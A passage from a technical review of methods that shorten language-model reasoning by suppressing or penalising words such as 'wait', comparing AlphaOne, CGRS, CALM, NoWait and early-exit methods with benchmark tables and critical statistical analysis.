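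The proof works because each kind of step repairs the damage the other does, and the equations show by how much. For reasoning, nobody has shown that a stretch of extra doubt repairs the harm done by a stretch of extra commitment, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the theory is undeveloped. The analogy predicts that a moderate amount of reflection works better than either extreme, but so would many other theories. It doesn't give a clear reason to prefer a cycle to a steady decline, because learning rates that only decline are also common and effective.

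### A schedule that depends only on position

The adjustment depends only on $t$. At token 450, the penalty is the same whether the problem is easy or hard, and whether the model has just made a mistake or just finished checking its work. TIP at least restarts its count when a new thought begins.

The schedule does depend on difficulty indirectly, through response length. With $A = 5$ and $C = 600$, a response that ends after 300 tokens gets only encouragement, +2.5 on average, while one that runs for 6,000 tokens gets ten full cycles, which average zero. Extra encouragement on short responses would be right if easy problems suffer from under-reflection. But even on MATH-500, most responses are probably longer than one cycle, so the effect must be small.

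A better defence of the wave is that it only delays the model's checks. If the model makes an error at token 300, just as the penalty begins, the adjustment returns to zero by token 600 and reaches its maximum by token 750. The model may well be able to correct the mistake a few hundred tokens late. Under NoWait's ban, it would have to correct the mistake without any of the listed words.

Other methods respond to what the model is doing. In *NeuReasoner*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) monitored a small set of the model's neurons and found that these stay active on hard problems but quickly go quiet on easy ones. Their program ends the reasoning early when the pattern indicates an easy problem. When the pattern indicates a mistake or aimless switching between attempts, the program inserts a special token that prompts the model to diagnose and correct what went wrong. Unlike a change to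 the logits, this method required them to train the detectors and to train the model to respond to the token.

### Encouragement first, then a forced exit

In *AlphaOne*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025; not the Zhang group behind SmartSwitch) switch from encouragement to suppression only once. Their method encourages slow thinking, their term for the text after a "wait", up to a chosen point and then cuts it off.

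The program first estimates the model's average reasoning length $N$ from ten questions and places the turning point at $T = 1.4N$ tokens. Before that point, it inserts "wait" after a paragraph break at position $t$ with probability

$$p(t) = 1 - \frac{t}{T}$$

For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2024, $N$ was 4,751, so the turning point $T$ is about 6,650. A paragraph break a quarter of the way to $T$ has a 75% chance of getting a "wait", and one halfway has a 50% chance. After $T$, the method replaces any "wait" the model writes with the marker that ends the reasoning. This is harsher than a ban, because a model that tries to reflect has to stop and answer.

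Each cell gives accuracy without and with AlphaOne, then the average number of tokens. OlympiadBench here has 675 olympiad mathematics problems, and Minerva has 272 university science problems.

| Benchmark | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | QwQ-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% → 30.0% (7,280 → 5,916) | 46.7% → 50.0% (6,648 → 6,827) | 40.0% → 53.3% (4,058 → 3,141) |
| AMC 2023 | 57.5% → 70.0% (5,339 → 4,952) | 82.5% → 90.0% (4,624 → 4,397) | 77.5% → 87.5% (2,901 → 2,286) |
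| MATH-500 | 79.2% → 81.0% (3,773 → 3,852) | 87.6% → 91.2% (3,239 → 4,337) | 90.2% → 89.4% (1,951 → 1,668) |
| OlympiadBench | 38.8% → 45.5% (5,999 → 4,944) | 50.4% → 55.7% (5,385 → 4,883) | 53.6% → 56.1% (3,230 → 2,504) |
| LiveCodeBench | 17.8% → 24.8% (6,990 → 5,426) | 43.5% → 49.8% (5,885 → 5,067) | 67.0% → 75.8% (5,092 → 5,824) |
| Minerva | 32.0% → 34.2% (4,935 → 4,586) | 40.4% → 42.3% (4,191 → 4,124) | 47.8% → 46.0% (2,199 → 1,441) |

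Averaged over the six benchmarks, accuracy rose by 6.2, 4.7 and 5.3 points, while the token count fell by 14%, 1% and 13%. The AIME and AMC scores look like single runs, but OlympiadBench and LiveCodeBench are much larger. The six gains on those two benchmarks average 6.1 points, with a standard error of at most 1.3 even if every score is a single run, so noise can't explain them. (The "QwQ-32B" in the table is probably the older QwQ-32B-Preview. The paper cites the preview's announcement, and 40.0% on AIME 2024 is close to the 38.3% that Wang and colleagues measured for it.)

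Responses again had a limit of 8,192 tokens, so a forced exit can raise accuracy simply by making the model answer in time. With the inserted "wait"s but no forced exit, the 1.5B model scored 47.5% on AMC, down from 57.5% unmodified, and the 7B model scored 75.0%, down from 82.5%, as both wrote longer responses. With the exit restored, they scored 70.0% and 90.0%. Zhang and colleagues say that a model pushed into slow thinking tends to stay there and rarely stops by itself.

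The exit can't be the whole explanation. When the chance of inserting "wait" was held constant instead of falling, a value as low as 10% gave poor results, while a wide range of higher values worked well. The larger model's results don't fit that explanation either. Its average response was shorter than $T$ on all six benchmarks, so many of its responses must have ended before the second phase began. Its accuracy still rose on four of the six, and its responses became shorter on every benchmark except LiveCodeBench. It is unclear why inserting "wait" would shorten them.

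Scores also varied with the inserted word. On AIME 2024, the 1.5B model scored 30.0% with "Wait", 20.0% with "Hmm" and 16.7% with "Alternatively", and the 7B model scored 50.0%, 46.7% and 43.3% respectively. With "Alternatively", both models scored lower than they did unmodified. The differences amount to only a few problems, but they are consistent with the idea that extra checking helps and extra switching hurts. CyclicReflex boosts "wait" and "alternatively" equally and at the same time, so it can't encourage one without the other.

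## Suppression only once the model seems sure of its answer

CyclicReflex and AlphaOne time their suppression of reflection words by token count, so they can block a check that the model needs. Two other methods first generate trial answers on a side branch to test whether the model has settled on an answer. These trial answers never enter the main reasoning and affect only the logits.

Huang, Lin and colleagues introduced the earlier method, CGRS, in *Efficient Reasoning for Large Reasoning Language Models via Certainty-Guided Reflection Suppression* (August 2025) and later presented it at AAAI, an artificial intelligence conference. Liu and colleagues released the other method, CALM, in October 2026.

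The coat problem shows that such a signal can indicate when the model has settled on an answer, but not whether the answer is right. In the trace with the needless check, a trial answer just before "Wait" would be 75, which is correct, so blocking the word would do no harm. In the other trace it would be 80, which is wrong, and the model might be just as sure of it.

### How CGRS works

Whenever the model writes a blank line, the program starts a side branch, adds the words "Final Answer" and an opening for a boxed answer, and lets the model complete it. It then measures how uncertain the model was about each token of that answer. The measure is entropy, which is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. If the trial answer has $n$ tokens with entropies $H_1, \dots, H_n$, its certainty is

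$$C = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H_i}{\ln |V|}$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. Dividing by $\ln |V|$, the largest possible entropy, keeps $C$ between 0 and 1. The program turns this into a suppression probability:

$$p = \max\left(0, \frac{C - \delta}{1 - \delta}\right)$$

The threshold $\delta$ is 0.9 in all the main experiments. Until the next blank line, the program makes a new random draw at each token, banning the reflection words for that token with probability $p$ and otherwise leaving the logits unchanged.

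The banned words are "wait", "but", "alternatively" and "hmm", in whatever spellings the tokenizer has for them. Huang and colleagues chose the spellings from responses to AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. These are also two of their four test sets, but the overlap probably matters little.

In their worked example, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B has to find the eighth term of the sequence 125/9, 25/3, 5, 3 and so on. When it has worked out the denominator, 703,125, its certainty is 0.926, so

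$$p = \frac{0.926 - 0.9}{1 - 0.9} = 0.26$$

Without suppression, the model simplifies 273,375/703,125 to the correct answer, 243/625, then writes "Wait a second", repeats the calculation and gets the same result. With CGRS, it simplifies the fraction and stops.

A suppression probability of 0.26 can't fully explain the difference, because it leaves the reflection words available at about three tokens in four. The model reached more blank lines before the point where it would have written "Wait", and the program recalculated $p$ at each one. By then the model had the simplified fraction in its context, so $p$ was probably much higher.

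Unlike a penalty, the random draw multiplies a word's probability by $1 - p$ on average, whatever that probability was. At $p = 0.26$, a "wait" at 95% falls to 70% and one at 5% falls to 3.7%. A penalty of 3 would nearly eliminate the less likely one.

### A threshold of 0.9 is loose

A certainty of 0.9 is easy to reach because the scale depends on the logarithm of the vocabulary size. The Qwen-based models have a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, whose logarithm is 11.9, so certainty exceeds 0.9 whenever the mean entropy is below about 1.2 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). A choice between three equally likely tokens has slightly less entropy than that. The table shows what CGRS would do with a trial answer of a single token.

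| Probabilities for the answer | Entropy in nats | $C$ | $p$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One answer is certain | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.33 | 0.973 | 0.73 |
| Two equally likely answers | 0.69 | 0.942 | 0.42 |
| Three equally likely answers | 1.10 | 0.908 | 0.08 |
| Four equally likely answers | 1.39 | 0.884 | 0 |

So the method still blocks reflection words at 42% of tokens when the model is evenly split between two answers. The certainty of 0.926 in the worked example corresponds to a mean entropy of 0.88 nats, which is higher than the entropy of an even two-way split at every token of the answer.

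Averaging entropy over the answer's tokens makes the threshold looser still. The prompt stops just before the opening brace of the boxed answer, so the trial answer to a multiple-choice question is probably a brace, a letter and another brace. Both braces are nearly certain. If each brace is a separate token, four equally likely letters give a mean entropy of only 0.46 nats, so $C = 0.961$ and $p = 0.61$. CGRS would then block most reflection words even though the answer was a random guess.

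### Does the timing matter?

Huang and colleagues tested this by replacing the certainty rule with a constant suppression probability. They used R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AMC 2023 and averaged the results over three runs.

| Suppression probability | Accuracy | Tokens | Change in tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (unmodified) | 87.5% | 5,861 | |
| 0.25 throughout | 81.7% | 3,729 | −36% |
| 0.5 throughout | 80.0% | 3,266 | −44% |
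| 1 throughout | 76.7% | 2,373 | −60% |
| Set by certainty | 88.3% | 3,406 | −42% |

The best evidence for CGRS comes from comparing its certainty rule with suppression at a constant probability. The certainty rule was 8.3 points more accurate than a constant probability of 0.5, with responses of similar length. It was also more accurate than a constant probability of 0.25, which removed fewer tokens.

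Each score comes from 120 answers, so the comparison isn't conclusive. The model got 106 right with the certainty rule, 105 with unmodified decoding, and 96 with a constant suppression probability of 0.5. The ten-answer gap between the certainty rule and constant suppression is a little under two standard errors. Chance is a less likely explanation, however, because a permanent ban reduces the number of correct answers by 13, slightly more than two standard errors, and accuracy falls steadily as the constant probability rises.

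Surprisingly, blocking the words at only a quarter of tokens shortened the responses by more than a third. One check often leads to another, so blocking the first may prevent several. Much of the reduction could also come from a few responses that would otherwise have run to the token limit.

### Losses behind the average

The same model did less well on two other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Accuracy | Tokens | Change in tokens |
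| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 52.2% → 52.2% | 10,662 → 7,597 | −29% |
| AMC 2023 | 87.5% → 88.3% | 5,861 → 3,406 | −42% |
| MATH-500 | 91.3% → 87.6% | 3,787 → 1,867 | −51% |
| GPQA Diamond | 36.2% → 32.8% | 7,191 → 3,876 | −46% |

The loss on MATH-500 is almost certainly real. Over three runs, the model gave about 55 fewer right answers out of 1,500, more than three times the standard error. The loss on GPQA Diamond could be chance. The GPQA scores also look low for this model, possibly because of the prompt or the grading. Song and colleagues reported 48.0% for it without suppression in *ThinkBrake*.

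Huang and colleagues describe the average accuracy losses over the four benchmarks as negligible. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the average fell by 1.6 points, less than half the loss on MATH-500. The average savings for their seven models ranged from 18.5% to 41.9%, with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B saving the most.

A loose threshold could explain the MATH-500 result. On an easier problem, the model probably has a good guess at the answer within a few paragraphs, before it has worked the problem through. CGRS can start blocking words as early as the first blank line, and its list includes "but", which CALM deliberately does not block.

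### Four matching answers

CALM measures whether the model keeps giving the same trial answer, not how confident it is in any one answer. The program divides the reasoning into steps of roughly 200 to 1,000 characters, mostly by merging short paragraphs, and takes a trial answer at the end of each step. It ignores spacing, capitalization and formatting when comparing answers. Once four answers in a row match and the model has written at least ten steps, the program starts suppressing only "wait", "alternatively" and "hmm".

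CALM changes nothing if four trial answers never match. Once it starts suppressing words, it continues for the rest of the reasoning, even if later trial answers would have differed. CGRS, by contrast, can lift its suppression at any blank line where certainty has fallen.

Liu and colleagues tried two versions. One bans the three words outright. The other adds a growing amount to their logits,

$$\eta(c) = -10\,(1 - \rho^c)$$

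where $c$ is the number of these words the model has written since its answers matched, and $\rho$ is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how quickly the penalty grows. The first word after agreement is free, because $\eta(0) = 0$. With $\rho = 0.98$, the best value in their tests, the penalty after 10 words is $10(1 - 0.817) = 1.83$, which divides the odds of another by about 6. After 50 words it is $10(1 - 0.364) = 6.36$, which divides them by nearly 600. A "wait" that would otherwise have had a 95% chance falls to 75% in the first case and 3% in the second.

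The penalty takes 18 words to reach 3, the strength TIP uses from the start of each thought. It therefore barely affects a response that makes a few checks after agreement, but increasingly penalizes one that keeps repeating "wait". This seems a sensible way to target runaway responses without forbidding an occasional correction.

### Matching answers can still be wrong

In a pilot experiment on OlympiadBench, stopping the reasoning once the trial answers matched would have lowered accuracy, so Liu and colleagues didn't stop it there. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave four matching answers in a row on 633 of the 675 problems. At that point, 46.0% of its trial answers were right, compared with 56.4% of its answers to the same problems when it finished reasoning normally.

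So on at least one problem in ten, the model repeated a wrong answer four times and later found the right one. When the program suppressed the three words once the answers agreed, the model used 19.9% fewer tokens after that point, and its final accuracy was comparable to that of full reasoning. Most of the later improvement evidently didn't depend on these words.

Many of these changes of answer may be guesses giving way to calculated results, rather than corrections of mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, the area of a polygon has the form $p^{a/b}$, and the model has to find $a + b + p$. It gave 5 as its trial answer several times before it had worked out the area. It then calculated the area as $2^{5/4}$, which makes the sum 11. The trial answers were guesses, and the model replaced them without having found a mistake in its reasoning. Suppressing "wait" does little harm in a case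 like this because the model only has to continue its calculation.

The pilot also limited trial answers to 30 tokens. Some olympiad answers are long expressions, so part of the 10.4-point gap may come from answers that didn't fit.

### CALM's main results

The main experiments used five benchmarks (MATH-500, OlympiadBench, GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023) with three runs each. The table shows average accuracy and, in brackets, average tokens.

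| Model | Unmodified | CALM with a ban | CALM with a growing penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.59% (8,254) | 65.73% (6,192) | 66.47% (6,518) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 70.61% (7,075) | 72.09% (5,758) | 72.75% (6,062) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 73.16% (6,968) | 73.23% (5,465) | 72.92% (5,745) |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 49.95% (7,915) | 50.20% (6,243) | 49.90% (6,460) |

The ban cut tokens by 18.6% to 25.0%, and the growing penalty cut them by 14.3% to 21.0%. Both versions shortened responses for every model on every benchmark.

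Liu and colleagues suggest that removing redundant reasoning slightly raised accuracy, but the gains depend on how they averaged the scores. They weighted each benchmark equally, so AIME's 30 problems count as much as OlympiadBench's 675. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, almost the entire gain from the ban comes from AIME, where the model got 38 of 90 answers right instead of 33.

GPQA Diamond also raises the averages, and its results are hard to trust. R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 16.50% there without suppression, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so many of its responses probably lacked an answer in the required format. It scored 25.25% with the ban, but the improvement may well come from a prompt for the final answer, which CALM adds after the reasoning once the trial answers have matched. Normal decoding apparently doesn't include this prompt. Dynasor, an early-exit method that also forces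 an answer, raised the score to 22.56%, while DEER, an early-exit method that never triggered on GPQA, scored 16.84%. Averaged over the other four benchmarks, this model's score fell from 58.3% to 56.4% with the ban.

When every mathematics problem counts equally, the ban lowered the accuracy of all four models, by 0.1 to 0.7 points. The average loss of 0.4 points is within its standard error of at most about 0.5. So CALM's ban probably reduces accuracy in mathematics very little, but there is no good evidence that it helps.

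The largest loss was on AMC 2023, where R1-Distill-Llama-8B fell from 81.67% to 75.83% with the ban and to 73.33% with the growing penalty. These drops amount to seven and ten fewer right answers out of 120. The drop with the ban is only slightly larger than its standard error, and the same model gained 2.5 points on AMC with CGRS, so this may be noise.

Average accuracy can hide new mistakes if they are offset by newly correct answers, so Liu and colleagues also measured the right-to-wrong rate, the share of problems that full reasoning solves and the shortened reasoning gets wrong. CALM had the lowest rate of the methods they compared. On MATH-500, this held for four models. With R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Dynasor's rate on that benchmark must be at least 7.2% and DEER's at least 2.5%, because their overall accuracy fell by that much. Some of these errors would happen anyway, since a model sampled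 at temperature 0.6 doesn't solve exactly the same problems twice. Measuring the rate between two unmodified runs would show how many.

### How much do the trial answers add?

Another test casts doubt on whether CALM needs to wait for matching answers. Liu and colleagues tested requirements of one to six matching answers, using R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and the ban. Accuracy varied by only 1.54 points and was highest at four, and every setting saved many tokens.

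When only one matching trial answer is required, the ban begins after the tenth step on every problem, whatever the trial answer is, because a single answer always matches itself. Accuracy with this setting was at least 64.2%, compared with 64.6% for unmodified decoding.

R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave four matching answers in a row on 84% of MATH-500 problems and on over 90% of the problems in each of the other benchmarks. On AIME 2025 it did so on 28 of the 30 problems, although it solved only 11 on average without suppression. CALM is therefore close to a ban that starts partway through almost every hard problem.

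This seems to conflict with the CGRS test, in which constant suppression lowered the same model's score by up to 10.8 points. But constant suppression began with the first token and included "but", whereas CALM suppresses nothing in the first ten steps and always allows "but". Waiting for the model to set up the problem may matter more than checking whether it is sure of its answer. A direct test would apply both signals to the same words and compare them with a fixed delay that removes the same number of tokens.

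The results for the growing penalty are less regular. A higher $\rho$ makes the penalty grow more slowly, so savings should shrink as $\rho$ rises. The table shows results for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which averaged 64.56% without suppression.

| $\rho$ | Penalty after 10 words | Average accuracy | Change in tokens, all benchmarks | Change in tokens, MATH-500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 8.93 | 64.90% | −18.7% | −22.1% |
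| 0.90 | 6.51 | 64.87% | −17.1% | −21.0% |
| 0.95 | 4.01 | 61.93% | −15.4% | −17.1% |
| 0.98 | 1.83 | 67.05% | −21.7% | −16.3% |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 63.76% | −17.0% | −14.7% |
| 0.995 | 0.49 | 64.82% | −12.8% | −13.2% |

On MATH-500 the savings shrink steadily, as expected. Over all five benchmarks, 0.98 has both the highest accuracy and the largest saving, while 0.95 has the lowest accuracy. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop at 0.95 to the penalty building up too quickly, but it builds up even faster at 0.90 and 0.80, where accuracy was about three points higher.

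Chance is a better explanation for the advantage of 0.98, and probably accounts for most of it. The AIME and AMC scores are all consistent with single runs, and the model solved 14 AIME problems at 0.98, compared with 10 to 12 at the other settings.

### Suppression against early exit

Early-exit methods use similar signals but end the reasoning. DEER takes a trial answer when the model writes a cue such as "Wait", and makes the model answer at once if its confidence in the trial answer is high enough. Dynasor takes trial answers at fixed intervals and exits when several in a row match. The table gives average accuracy and the change in tokens from unmodified decoding. The first three rows are from Huang and colleagues, who used four benchmarks, and the others are from Liu and colleagues, who used five. "Suppression" means CGRS in the first three rows and CALM's ban in the others.

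| Model | Unmodified | Suppression | DEER | Dynasor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.8% | 65.2% (−42%) | 64.7% (−21%) | 59.0% (−43%) |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 61.7% | 64.7% (−19%) | 61.8% (−18%) | 59.7% (−24%) |
| QwQ-32B | 80.2% | 80.8% (−31%) | 79.7% (−13%) | 72.6% (−20%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.6% | 65.7% (−25%) | 64.5% (−19%) | 57.4% (−33%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 70.6% | 72.1% (−19%) | 70.0% (−10%) | 68.7% (−8%) |
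| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 73.2% | 73.2% (−22%) | 72.4% (−13%) | 69.5% (−12%) |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 50.0% | 50.2% (−21%) | 48.9% (−5%) | 44.4% (−34%) |

(In the CGRS paper, the printed average for DEER on the Llama model is 56.4%, but its four scores average 61.8%, and the printed saving is also wrong. The table uses the corrected figures.)

In every row, suppression was more accurate than DEER and removed more tokens. Dynasor sometimes removed even more but was always the least accurate. It did especially badly on GPQA Diamond, where it cut R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's responses to 561 tokens in the CGRS experiments and lowered its score from 36.2% to 22.2%, below the level of guessing. Dynasor only checks whether the model's answers match, so it can stop a model that is just repeating its first guess at a multiple-choice question.

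The averages don't show how often each method acts. In the CALM experiments, DEER's confidence threshold was so high that it never ended the reasoning early on GPQA, which lowered its average saving. The comparison is closer on MATH-500, where DEER exited often. The next table lists both sets of results for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH-500 in order of length.

| Method | Experiments | Tokens | Accuracy |
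| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CGRS | Huang and colleagues | 1,867 | 87.6% |
| Dynasor | Huang and colleagues | 2,070 | 81.8% |
| DEER | Huang and colleagues | 2,272 | 89.6% |
| DEER | Liu and colleagues | 2,436 | 89.8% |
| Dynasor | Liu and colleagues | 2,655 | 85.1% |
| CALM with a ban | Liu and colleagues | 2,843 | 92.3% |
| CALM with a growing penalty | Liu and colleagues | 3,152 | 92.5% |
| Unmodified | Huang and colleagues | 3,787 | 91.3% |
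| Unmodified | Liu and colleagues | 3,847 | 92.3% |

Dynasor is clearly worse than the others. Among the others, accuracy rises with response length up to about 2,800 tokens, whether the method suppresses words or ends the reasoning. DEER is more accurate than CGRS and less accurate than CALM, as its response length would suggest. On this benchmark, how much reasoning a method removes seems to matter more than how it removes it. A fair test would adjust DEER's threshold until its responses were as long as those with suppression.

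Suppression has a clearer advantage over early exit with QwQ-32B. Early exit inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, but Huang and colleagues note that this model often continues to reflect after the marker. In their experiments, DEER saved only 13% of the model's tokens, while CGRS, which doesn't depend on the marker, saved 31%.

### What the trial answers cost

Generating a trial answer takes a little extra computation. The program can reuse the model's stored computations for the text so far, so the model only has to process a short prompt and generate the answer. The prompt adds little time because the model processes all its tokens at once, whereas it has to generate the answer one token at a time.

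CGRS needs a trial answer at every blank line. Suppose, for illustration, that the model writes a blank line every 50 tokens and that each trial answer takes 10 tokens. The average AMC response of 3,406 tokens would need 68 trial answers, or 680 extra tokens, which would reduce the token saving from 42% to about 30%.

The trial answers can also slow the response. Reflection words often open a paragraph, so the program needs the new suppression probability before the model writes its next token. The program can pause the main reasoning until the trial answer is ready, or continue with the old probability and risk letting the model write "wait". Huang and colleagues' algorithm updates the probability before the next token, which implies a pause.

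CALM should need fewer trial answers, because it merges short paragraphs into longer steps and doesn't need any more trial answers after four have matched. If they never match, it needs them throughout the response and saves nothing.

The published token counts may leave out the trial answers. Huang and colleagues don't say whether theirs include them, and they report no running times. Liu and colleagues say that trial answers add tokens for DEER. With the three Qwen-based models, its GPQA responses became 0.7% to 2.3% longer even though it never exited early. They don't say whether CALM's counts include trial answers. If the counts leave them out, the comparison favours CALM. With R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, CALM's ban used 461 fewer tokens than DEER on average, which is about the length of 46 trial answers of 10 tokens each.

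Frequent trial answers can cancel out the savings. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, Dynasor made QwQ-32B's responses 12% longer on average and 25% longer on MATH-500, although some of that may be text the model wrote after a forced exit. Starting CALM's ban after a fixed ten steps would avoid this overhead because it requires no trial answers.

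## What models write when the words are banned

A ban on "wait" might stop a model from checking its work, or the model might check anyway and introduce the check with a different phrase. Writing the word could trigger a check, because everything the model writes becomes part of its own input, and text that has just reached "wait" usually continues with a doubt. In that case, the ban would remove the check. If the word only labels a check the model was about to make anyway, the ban would change little beyond the wording.

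### Checks that survive the ban

Wang, Feng and colleagues print two responses from Qwen3-32B to the same AMC problem, one generated normally and one under NoWait's ban. The problem gives two equations for positive numbers $x$ and $y$, $y^3 = x^2$ and $(y - x)^2 = 4y^2$, and asks for $x + y$. Under the ban, the model expands the second equation and factors it into $(x - 3y)(x + y) = 0$. It rules out $x + y = 0 $ because both numbers are positive, then finds $x = 27$, $y = 9$ and a sum of 36.

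The model then writes "Hold on", puts both numbers back into both equations and confirms that they fit. It solves the problem a second time by substituting $x = y^{3/2}$ and gets 36 again. Without the ban, it solves the problem five times. The ban removed three of the four repeat solutions in this case, and the model still checked its answer.

Wang, Feng and colleagues present the example as evidence that NoWait keeps the necessary checks and drops the rest. They count discarding the root as one of the two surviving checks, but it is an ordinary step of the solution that also appears in the unmodified response. They don't discuss the second solution, which looks like the kind of repetition the ban should prevent.

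The response also contains words that the ban should have blocked. "BUT hold on" begins another check, and "ALTERNATIVE APPROACH" introduces the second solution. The model may have spelled these words from pieces that match no listed word, such as "B" and "UT". A lower-case "but" also appears, directly after a dash.

The same response includes "know", "anything" and "against", which contain the listed words "now", "any" and "again". The manual filter seems to have left ordinary words like these unbanned, at least for this model, so NoWait probably interferes less with normal sentences than its substring rule alone would.

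This example shows that a ban doesn't always stop a model from checking its work. It doesn't show how often checks survive, particularly since the researchers chose it to illustrate their method. The model also made no mistake in this response, so the checks only confirmed a right answer. The example therefore doesn't show whether the model would have caught a wrong answer, which is more important.

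The paper's other example is less reassuring. QvQ-72B-Preview watched a video of a pendulum and had to say how the pendulum's energy changes, ignoring friction, when the experimenter adds something to the set-up. Normally, the model used 2,119 tokens to consider several things she might have added, recall that energy is conserved, compare the five options and choose "keep same". Under the ban, it chose the same option in 445 tokens, but it only described the video, without mentioning conservation of energy or weighing any of the options.

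Wang, Feng and colleagues call this response more straightforward and say that the answer follows from the model's analysis, but such an analysis is hard to find. The answer may reflect knowledge that the model didn't write out, or it may be a guess. Either way, the ban removed hesitation, but much of the missing text was reasoning about physics.

### How much text goes with the word

NoWait shortened QwQ-32B's responses by 16% to 31%, although "wait" makes up less than half a percent of the model's text at the rate Kou and colleagues measured. If the word only labeled reasoning that the model would do anyway, banning it would shorten a response by little more than the word itself.

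In the CALM experiments, Liu and colleagues' late ban on "wait" alone shortened R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's average MATH-500 response by 805 tokens, from 3,847. At QwQ-32B's rate, a 3,847-token response would contain "wait" about 17 times. The smaller model may use the word more often, but not nearly often enough for its removal alone to account for the reduction.

Banning the words removes whole passages. Some of these may be loops in runaway responses rather than useful checks, and average lengths can't distinguish the two. But "wait" can't be purely a label, because the model often doesn't write the same passage using a different word to introduce it.

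The text that remains doesn't seem to read any worse. Liu and colleagues had a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, grade reasoning from 10 to 100 in steps of 10. Average scores with CALM's ban were slightly higher than without it:

| Quality | Unmodified | CALM with a ban |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 91.0 | 92.8 |
| Coherence | 90.2 | 92.7 |
| Justification | 89.8 | 92.2 |
| Conciseness | 60.5 | 65.3 |

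The CALM paper attributes the lower scores for unmodified reasoning to unresolved contradictions and derivations abandoned midway. The differences are small, and a grading model may reward a tidy argument even if it lacks the right checks. CALM leaves the early reasoning unchanged, so these scores don't apply to a ban that starts at the first token. The pendulum response would probably have scored badly on justification.

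### Before and after the answer settles

The value of a check depends on whether the model already has the right answer. Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, use this to divide "wait" into two kinds. They cut a response off at successive points, prompt the model for its answer and calculate the probability of the correct one. For an answer with digits $d_1, \dots, d_n$, this is

$$P(\text{answer}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(d_i \mid d_{<i}, \text{ reasoning so far})$$

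In responses that reach the right answer, this probability usually jumps rather than rising gradually as the model works. The researchers place the jump where the average of the next four measurements exceeds the average of the previous four by the most. They call a "wait" before the jump a *rethink* and one after it a *recall*. Typical rethinks continue with "but actually" and change or extend the reasoning, while typical recalls continue with "let me double-check".

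The "wait" in the first coat trace is a rethink, because it comes while the model still has the price as 80. The one in the second trace is a recall, because the model has already found 75.

A recall should be safer to remove, because the model would already give the right answer if it stopped. The check can confirm that answer, which only adds length, or wrongly overturn it. Its main benefit is catching a later slip, such as miscopying the result. Removing a rethink is riskier, since the passage it opens might be the one that leads to the answer.

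Dividing the words this way requires the right answer, which a decoding program doesn't have. CGRS and CALM use the model's own trial answers instead, so if the model keeps repeating a wrong answer, a rethink can look like a recall.

Hwang and colleagues compared R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with s1.1-32B, a successor to s1 that was built on the same 32-billion-parameter base and trained on about 1,000 examples of R1's reasoning. The two models wrote similar numbers of recalls, but s1.1 wrote about 1.5 times as many rethinks. The R1 model's rethinks were about four times as likely as s1.1's to precede a rise of more than 80% in the probability of the right answer over the next 384 tokens. Only 1.6% of s1.1's rethinks preceded a rise close to 100%.

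These figures don't show that the word caused the rise. By definition, a rethink comes before the biggest jump in the response, so any rethink within 384 tokens of a large jump will count as a success. A "so" or a comma in the same place would also count. A model that writes more rethinks will also have a lower success rate, because each response has only one biggest jump. That could explain a factor of about 1.5, which leaves a factor of about 2.7 for something else, perhaps better timing in the R1 model. Comparing "wait" with other words at the same distance from the jump would help test whether the word itself matters.

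In R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the average probability of "wait" immediately after a blank line was 15.4% in responses that ended in a right answer and 25.8% in those that ended in a wrong one. For "alternatively", the averages were 3.7% and 9.0%. Problem difficulty could easily explain both differences. Whatever the cause, a large share of these words occurs in responses that fail anyway, and removing a "wait" from a response that would have been wrong can't lower accuracy.

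### The state before the word

If the word is a label, the model should contain signs of the coming check before it writes anything. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, looked for such signs in R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They trained a *crosscoder*, a small network that describes the activations of two models as combinations of a shared set of features. Theirs had 32,768 features and covered the distilled model and its base model.

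They then estimated how much each feature contributes to "wait". If $M(x)$ is the total probability of all spellings of "wait" after the text $x$, the contribution of feature $f_j$ is

$$m_j(x) = M(x) - M(x \mid f_j = 0)$$

A positive value means switching the feature off would make "wait" less likely. Calculating this for every feature would take too long, so they approximated it using gradients. They did this on texts that stop just before a "wait" and kept the 50 features that raise its probability most and the 50 that lower it most.

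Features in the first group mostly respond to backtracking, especially to the words "wait" and "but". The second group is more varied and includes features that respond when the model concludes or restarts from an earlier step. It also has more of the features found only in the distilled model, which suggests that training on R1's reasoning taught the model both when to write "wait" and when not to.

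To test the features, Troitskii and colleagues strengthened or reversed each one while the model continued working on a single problem, finding three primes that add up to 100. They tried ten strengths for each of the 100 features and let the model write up to 200 tokens each time. Strengthening a feature from the first group often produced nothing but "wait wait wait". The researchers also print continuations for four features with more varied effects, one from the first group and three from the second. One feature made the model go back to the beginning, another made it recall unrelated facts, and another made it repeat that it didn't know. Strengthening the fourth made the model wrap up, while reversing it made the model look for another possibility.

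The restarts are the best evidence in this study that "wait" is a label for restarting. At one strength, the model wrote "Wait, let me go back" and considered another approach. At a higher strength, it also restarted, but wrote "Let me get back to the main point" instead.

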